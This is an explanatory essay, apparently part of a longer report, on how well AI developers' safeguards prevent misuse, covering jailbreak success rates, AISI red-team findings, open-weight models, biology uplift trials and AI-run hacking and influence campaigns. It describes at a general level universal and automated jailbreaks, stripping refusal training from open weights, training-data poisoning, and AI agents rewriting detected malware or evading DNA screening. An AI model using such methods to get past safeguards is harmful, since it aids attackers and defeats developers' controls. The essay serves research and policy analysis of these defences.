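Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' own reports about models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, often by placing them in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The figure doesn't measure how often models answer harmful questions, but it is a good starting point for estimating what attackers can achieve through repeated attempts.

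If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, that chance must be about 6.7%:

1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50, or 50%.

A safeguard that stops 93% of attempts stops only about half of the people who try ten times. Out of 1,000 people, about 70 would succeed if each tried once, and about 500 would if each tried ten times.

With a second safeguard that is just as strong and fails independently, the chance of getting past both in one attempt is 0.067 × 0.067, or about 0.45%.

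| Attempts by one person | Chance of success against one safeguard | Chance of success against two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 50% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 97% | 20% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 36% |

With two safeguards, about 44 of the 1,000 people would succeed within ten attempts, and one person would need about 154 attempts for an even chance of success. Bans help by limiting the number of attempts. If the company banned each user after three failures, a user's chance of success would be about 19% with one safeguard and 1.3% with two, provided nobody opened a new account.

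Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so the tenth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. Or half of the attackers may know a method that always works, while the other half never succeed. This would also produce a 50% success rate, but banning users after three failures wouldn't stop anyone who was going to succeed.

Safeguards can also fail together. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several layers. If the same trick works on both the model and the filter, the figures for two safeguards are too optimistic.

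Even so, the calculation shows why developers need very low failure rates. To keep one person's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts below 1%, a company would have to block about 99.9% of such attempts. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic required protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It applied this standard to requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower aim than stopping every harmful request.

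### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own experts try to defeat AI safeguards. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. AISI found one in every system it tested. But according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, safeguards against some kinds of request had become much harder to beat. The experts needed about 40 times as long to beat the biological misuse safeguards of one model as those of another released six months earlier.

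In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month, Xander Davies (2025) said the time needed to get past safeguards had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, which is about the same ratio. Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks systems, with permission, to find their weaknesses. He also reported that protection was uneven. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes.

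Safeguards don't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable. Davies found that scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying the differences usually come from how much effort and money companies have put into defences. This supports Amodei's view that the risk depends on developers' choices.

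Less encouragingly, the experts always got past the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team shares such findings with the companies so that they can fix the problem. Three months earlier, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs will be a weaker measure of how safe a model is.

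Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break would deter a casual user but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. They may not deter casual users for long either, since only one person has to find a universal jailbreak and share it. Protection then depends on how soon the company notices. Bengio and colleagues also mention evidence that breaking safeguards is becoming easier relative to building them. In one experiment, as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. In a public contest, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful prompt injections.

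### Holding back the strongest models

A company can also decide not to offer a model to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) by itself from start to finish. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

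Restricted release avoids most of the problem of repeated attempts, because most malicious people never get access to the model. But it also prevents a small hospital outside the programme from using the model to check its own systems. The hospital benefits if a supplier repairs the software it uses, though finding 10,000 flaws is only the first step in repairing them.

The company also has to keep thieves from copying the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, which found that the companies did worst at protecting weights.

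Anthropic tried a compromise in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. According to its launch announcement, the safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. When the filters wrongly flag an honest user's request, the user gets a less capable answer instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can make the filters more sensitive. A malicious user whose request is caught gets only as much help as the weaker model can provide, but any request the filters miss still goes to the stronger model.

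By November Anthropic had decided to pause the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in Amodei's words, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This pause is separate from the six-week delay in training its next model. The aim is for safety measures to keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

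The pause delayed some launches, which Amodei describes as costly, so it is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than an essay would be. It also means that, by the company's own account, its filters were no longer adequate for its models. Meanwhile, a competitor with lower standards can still sell or give away a similar model.

### Models that nobody can recall

The man who wants to break into the hospital could avoid nearly all these obstacles by downloading an open-weight model. He would need no account, so nobody could check his identity, read his requests or ban him. He could run the model without filters. The model would still be trained to refuse some requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily.

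The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars. Davies found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Developers can't undo the release of an open-weight model. When a company discovers people misusing a closed model, it can improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Copies of an open-weight model stay on private computers, where the developer can't update or even count them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most widely used tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

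How much this matters for more advanced dangers depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI compared them on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulation that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

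Open models were also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar results on the short tasks, cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded there might not be able to break into a well-protected company. AISI also warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large advances Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

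The first evidence on that came in July, from Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't block requests for help with attacks.

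In August another Chinese company, Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 but at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). In ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. The article adds that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, screened requests and monitored the model's work. Z.ai later made the weights public, after which it could screen and monitor only the people who used its own service.

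Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 in September and found it strong at building exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on, though that doesn't mean AISI's experts would fail. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But CAISI, which doesn't sell AI models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

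Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 still has clear limits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 may therefore be close to Mythos Preview at helping an attacker write an exploit but much weaker at carrying out a whole attack.

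### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If developers can't keep safeguards on an open model, they can try to stop it from learning anything very dangerous in the first place, for example by removing harmful material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues say this appears to protect open-weight models more robustly than other methods, and that it may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. This makes sense because making a weapon takes a lot of specialised knowledge, while a model can learn insults almost anywhere.

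Trying to make a finished model forget has been less successful. Researchers have reversed such "unlearning" with fewer than 100 training examples.

Training datasets are so large that nobody can be sure of filtering out every harmful document. Filtering also does little to prevent hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well has most of the knowledge needed to attack it. Few developers would give up their models' coding ability, which is one of the most valuable capabilities they sell.

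In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering in open-weight models that work with proteins removed the dangerous ability without doing much damage to the models' other abilities. But further training could restore what the filtering had removed, so the protection might not last. Filtering is therefore better at making misuse harder than at preventing it entirely. That is still valuable if the people who most want to cause a disaster lack the skill or money to retrain a model.

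### The dispute over open models

AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. The hospital in the example could run one on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an AI company. It could also adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier could change or withdraw the model without warning. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Developers of closed models often adopt protections that others first developed on open models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with a service that scans software for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders too.

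At Ai4, Ng accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to win laws that would "block software that is free for communities to use", Buntz reported. He pointed out that companies that had warned of human extinction were now lobbying against open models. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a similar complaint in 2025, saying Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it".

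The motive Ng describes is real, because a ban on open models would leave the companies that sell closed ones with fewer competitors and more power. But two governments' testers have also found a danger, which weakens his charge. Hinton has no closed model to sell either, and open-weight models illustrate his doubts about preventing misuse most clearly. Evidence of danger still doesn't prove that a ban would do more good than harm, especially for defenders who can't afford a closed model.

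Li told the same audience that the choice between open and closed models was artificial and that there were "shades of gray". Recent releases support her view. Developers can publish their research but keep the weights, offer a model to vetted partners, or release the weights of a version with filtered training data. Z.ai moved from one degree of openness to another within a few weeks. A company can open a restricted model later but can't restrict one after publishing its weights, so it makes sense to begin cautiously and test a model before releasing them.

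Li's comparison with nuclear physics has a similar limit, because a government can lock up uranium, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another copy.

### Chinese models in American companies

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so the dispute is now also about national security. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report that contains the estimate of a few thousand dollars. They compared Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the chairs expect removing Chinese models to take years and cost billions too.

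The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Airbnb uses adapted Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which the committees said greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

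The chairs want the United States to develop its own open models. That would reduce companies' dependence on Chinese models, but it may not help prevent criminal misuse. An American open model would be just as impossible to recall. It would reduce misuse only if its developers tested it carefully and left out dangerous knowledge, and even then criminals could still use a Chinese one.

A ban would have the same weakness, because it might stop Airbnb from using Chinese models but wouldn't stop a gang in another country. A court might also strike it down. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as saying that banning freely available models could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

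The chairs also argue that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. The evidence suggests the gap is still close to six months. Five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its findings on GLM-5.3, which is within AISI's range of four to seven months. But a gap of that length is not reassuring once the older models are dangerous too, and Mythos Preview was already too dangerous for Anthropic to release without restrictions.

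If federal investigators are right that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from American models, better access checks on closed models might lengthen the delay before similar open ones appear.

### Prevention, delay or defence elsewhere

Amodei writes that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. The evidence largely supports this for any single closed model. Some companies have made their models far harder to misuse than others have, and companies can make attempts rarer by restricting access. But a malicious person needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, and careful developers can't prevent misuse of a model they don't control. GLM-5.3 is such a model for some kinds of hacking.

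AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Even safeguards that hold for only five months would give defenders that long to find and repair flaws that the next open model will be able to exploit. Project Glasswing suggests that defenders can find flaws quickly, but a hospital that can't switch off its scanners to install updates may need longer to repair them. The gap has also been shrinking. If it shrinks further, restricted releases will give defenders less time, and they will have to work faster.

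Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences outside the model, where a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model the attacker uses. These defences also don't depend on guessing whether someone asking about a hospital is a thief or its head of security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre already urges organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defence, and Amodei agrees that AI will be among the best tools for this. But resilience costs money that many hospitals don't have, and it can't undo every kind of harm, such as the harm to a child whose image has already been misused.

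For hacking, the evidence best supports the view that safeguards only delay misuse, because capable open models have followed closed ones within months. Safeguards on the model have better prospects of preventing misuse for biological weapons, because developers have concentrated their efforts there and filtering training data can remove some of the specialised knowledge, though AISI's experts eventually got past those safeguards too. Prevention looks least promising for more ordinary harms. Models whose safeguards against biological misuse held for hours produced other harmful content after ten minutes' work.

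## How much AI helps attackers and defenders

Keeping malicious users away from AI prevents harm only to the extent that AI would help them, and so far that varies by the kind of attack. AI has greatly improved beginners' answers to biology problems on a screen, but in the largest laboratory trial it made no clear difference to whether they could do the lab work. Hackers already get a lot of help from AI, and propagandists seem to get less. Defenders can use the same models, though they probably have more to gain in software than in biology.

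### Measuring what AI adds

The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give both the same task, and let only one use AI. The other group uses ordinary tools, usually the internet with its AI features blocked. Researchers often divide the AI group's success rate by the other group's. If 12 in 100 people succeed with AI and 8 in 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 1.5, although only four more people in every hundred succeeded.

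How much a model appears to help attackers depends on which tools it is compared with. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection wanted to know what it would add to models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. Reflection compared the help they got from Beam with the help they got from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The result wasn't statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

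Comparing a new model with existing ones helps in deciding whether to release it, but can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five models in a row each raise an attacker's chances of success by 10% over the previous model, each release looks almost harmless, but together they raise those chances by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

### Trials with biology beginners

The early trials on biological weapons found that AI gave little extra help. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a slight advantage over the internet, and that this advantage could have been due to chance. RAND, an American research organisation, compared attack plans that teams had made with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable they were. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review both studies in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Both studies used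 models far weaker than today's.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

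Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. Biology specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how well beginners would do and how much AI would help them.

AI may still have helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the beginners' chances or more than doubled them. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

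Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for the trial, and its members would welcome a finding that AI helped only a little. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which ones came from participants who had access to AI.

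*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had a very different result. It tested novices on eight groups of biology problems done on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest ones. With AI, novices were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

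The study by Zhang and colleagues had only 57 participants, and ten of them did most of the written and multiple-choice work, but an effect this large is still hard to dismiss. The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices using them did, so people who learn to use the models better could gain even more. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

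The two studies are consistent if AI supplies knowledge but not the hands-on skill to apply it. Both tested models from around mid-2025, which are now well out of date. In its report on misuse, discussed below, Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

### Whether beginners or trained people gain more

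AI could make a biological attack more likely by giving beginners knowledge that used to take years to acquire, or by making trained people faster and better at what they already do. Experts disagree about which is the greater danger.

The laboratory trial suggests that beginners lack what biologists call tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and is hard to write down. Critics think this barrier is lower than it looks. According to an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, trials like this one understate the danger, and the newest models can accurately guide a person through recreating a dangerous virus. Accurate guidance is of little use to someone who can't follow it, but one of the trial's results supports the critics. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the group without AI managed it.

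People with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. On one test of practical virology, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mainly speed and breadth. They expect states to gain less in relative terms, since states already employ experts, but note that a small improvement can matter more in a well-equipped laboratory.

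Relative uplift can mislead. Suppose AI triples a beginner's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and raises a trained team's chance from 20% to 25%. The beginner's relative uplift is far larger, but AI would have to help 2,500 such beginners to add as much danger as it does by helping the one team. The dispute therefore depends partly on how many people in each group want to cause a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable count.

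The few known cases of AI use in research that could support biological weapons involve trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five in which scientists used the company's models after getting around its ban on users in their countries. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers.

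The help researchers received from Anthropic's models varied a lot. Filters limited one influenza researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In another case, the newer Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, mostly ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that state-linked researchers want its models badly enough to evade its rules, but it does not conclude that an attack is imminent.

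These cases can't show whether beginners or experts gain more. Anthropic found them among people who were hiding their location, a search more likely to turn up foreign laboratories than a lone beginner at home. Anthropic also competes with companies in some of the countries it blocks. But the cases do show a problem for safeguards, because much of the scientists' work on venoms and toxins passed through Anthropic's filters, which it designed mainly to keep beginners from making known weapons. Anthropic now thinks it can offer its strongest biology tools safely only to users it has vetted.

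Attackers also need materials. Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, and nearly everyone still failed. Someone acting alone would first have to obtain all this without attracting attention. Chan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested. But robots can already do some laboratory work from AI-written instructions, so hands-on skill may become less of an obstacle for anyone with access to such robots.

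### Hacking campaigns that used AI

Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, and AI already does much of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. According to Veiga, the hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies worldwide.

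Anthropic called the campaign a fundamental change in how attackers use AI. A year later, it reported that the campaign's method, in which AI carries out the attack largely by itself, had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated. In most of the operations in its September 2026 report, AI did the work or coordinated it, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes fraud and weapons development as well as hacking.

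| Operation | People behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Hackers whom Anthropic links to the Russian state | They targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Theft and extortion | Suspected members of the ShinyHunters group | About 200 organisations lost data through one software supplier |
| Fake dating apps | A Chinese app company | More than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
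| Guided weapons | A group in northern Yemen | They test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed |

Anthropic judges AI's help to the attackers in these cases by how much it increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. In one attack, the extortionists went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group used AI agents that noticed when security products detected its malware and then rewrote the malware. Each detection used to give defenders some time, because attackers had to build new tools. Anthropic warns that attackers may now replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

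It also concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic had reported something similar in June, after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users were distinguished more by how well they coordinated AI tools than by their technical skill. Of the accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

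This evidence is weaker than a trial because there is no comparison group. Gangs stole data and extorted companies long before they had AI, and nobody knows what these gangs would have achieved without it. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it sees only its own customers. But without AI, an operation that holds thousands of conversations at once would need a large staff, so AI must at least have made it much cheaper. The gains appear smaller in the weapons cases, where the people already had the hardware and expertise and used Claude to write software.

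### What Mythos added

None of the attackers in these hacking cases used Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos family. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, some critics suspected exaggeration, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several tests and its release caused no disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding software flaws separately from building exploits for them.

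Epoch AI found a real jump in AI models' ability to build exploits. On its index of about fifteen tests, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The critics who saw little difference had often looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models got nearly full marks.

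The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase must have come from people searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had.

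This combination is somewhat worse for defenders than the reverse would have been, because attackers need an exploit, while defenders can repair a flaw without building one. Building exploits still helps defenders somewhat, since it confirms which suspected flaws are real and saves them from chasing false alarms.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

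### Influence operations

AI seems to have made less difference to propaganda, at least in the cases that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both.

The Russians ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on Indian communities in Latin America. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though it also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the center published was original work by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

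The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 for impact, the first at that level it had disrupted. So the more successful of the two campaigns depended heavily on real people and used AI largely for office work.

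Huo (2026) found in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports helped investigators link Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it. The reports are less reliable as evidence that the campaigns succeeded, since their writers had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses. Still, some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

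Operators of an Iranian influence campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under those names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also posted many AI-written comments on social media, but the comments drew little attention.

Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings, because researchers can make sure that their volunteers read a message, whereas a propagandist has to find readers who trust the source, and writing more messages doesn't solve that problem. OpenAI can't rule out that the operators produced other material with other companies' models.

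### Who gains more

Hinton expected many cyberattacks because, he argued, an attacker has to succeed only once while a defender has to succeed every time. Egan reported that Hinton acknowledged the common reply that defenders may have more resources, and added that the future is very uncertain.

His rule is true of a whole campaign but not of a single break-in. A break-in usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to succeed at every one, while the defender can stop the attack by catching it once. Suppose a break-in takes six steps, and defenders have a 30% chance of catching the attacker at each. One attack succeeds about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), but a gang that attacks 20 equally well-defended companies has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. If defenders improve their chance at each step to 50%, the gang's chance falls to 27%.

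AI changes both numbers. It lets the gang attack more companies for the same money, and it lets a company watch for intruders at steps nobody used to monitor. The calculation doesn't determine who gains more, but it does suggest that small improvements in defence help a lot because their effects multiply, and that companies without them will suffer most of the attacks.

Defenders' best hope is to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. Project Glasswing gave them a head start on this. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, calls this approach "differential access". IAPS still wants policymakers to treat AI's growing hacking ability as a national security risk that needs urgent action.

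A more ambitious approach, called formal verification, is to prove mathematically that a program doesn't have certain flaws. Testers usually run a program on many inputs to see whether it crashes, but they can't try every input. A proof covers them all, and a computer checks the proof. Formal verification used to be far too slow for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system.

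Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are shared code that programmers use to build larger programs. Anthropic did this work with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to repair flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

Hinton's rule no longer applies when a proof covers a route into a program, because a million attempts on that route will fail as surely as one. But the proofs apply only to 239 specific points of entry, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a simplified model of one kind of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also don't stop an intruder who logs in with somebody else's credentials, as the extortionists in Anthropic's September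 report often did.

Speed may matter more than skill. When a supplier publishes a repair, it also tells attackers where the flaw was. If attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw and a hospital takes 30 days to install the repair, the hospital is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 28 days, even though it installs the repair as quickly as before. Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The national security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats.

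### Why biology is harder to repair

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people from a new virus is far slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine. Making and distributing billions of doses took much longer.

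Biology is harder for attackers too. A hacker can try an exploit thousands of times at almost no cost, but experiments with living things take weeks and often fail for reasons that computers don't predict. A biological attack is therefore much harder to carry out than a cyberattack. But it could also be much harder to stop, which is a good reason to accept stricter limits on AI's help with biology than with programming, even though there is currently stronger evidence that AI helps hackers.

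Defences outside the AI model are especially valuable. DNA synthesis is one of the best places for a check, because an attacker with a design on a computer still needs physical material. The many companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This check works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight one without safeguards.

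But Chan and colleagues warn that much screening works by checking whether an order resembles known threats. AI can help design sequences that look different but do the same thing, and in one set of tests, every AI agent was better at evading screening than the typical human expert. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on the spot, so they don't need to order it. Screening would be more reliable if it judged what a sequence is likely to do, and if the rules also covered these machines.

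Disease surveillance is another defence if prevention fails. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for new viruses. If cases double every five days, an outbreak noticed 15 days sooner is an eighth of the size. Surveillance also works against natural epidemics, so it is worth funding even if nobody ever attacks. But an early warning achieves little without tests, protective equipment and factories ready to make vaccines. AI can help with the response. During the Covid pandemic, researchers used it to predict which variants would escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

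### Signs that one side is gaining

The number of software flaws that companies disclose is a poor guide to whether attackers or defenders are ahead in cybersecurity, because it rises both when software gets worse and when defenders search harder. It would be more informative to compare how long attackers take to exploit a flaw after it is published with how long hospitals, banks and other organisations take to install the fix. If attackers' time falls faster, they are gaining. If break-ins become rarer at organisations that install fixes promptly, defenders are gaining, even if total losses from cybercrime keep growing as experts forecast.

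It would also be encouraging if strong new models kept finding very few flaws in software that others had already examined, as Mythos Preview did in curl. That could mean well-maintained programs are running out of flaws that AI can find. The evidence for this would be stronger if attackers also stopped finding new ways into those programs.

For biology, researchers need to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, more participants and some people who already have training. If about 5% of each group finished again, that would be reassuring about beginners. If many more people finished with AI than without it, lack of hands-on skill would be becoming less of a barrier. Governments can also send harmless test orders to DNA suppliers and publish the share that suppliers catch. A falling share would mean that AI-assisted design was improving faster than the screening.

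In propaganda, attackers would be gaining on defenders if an operation reached a large audience with AI alone, but the Russian campaign in Latin America still needed employees who believed in their work.

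## How the three questions affect one another

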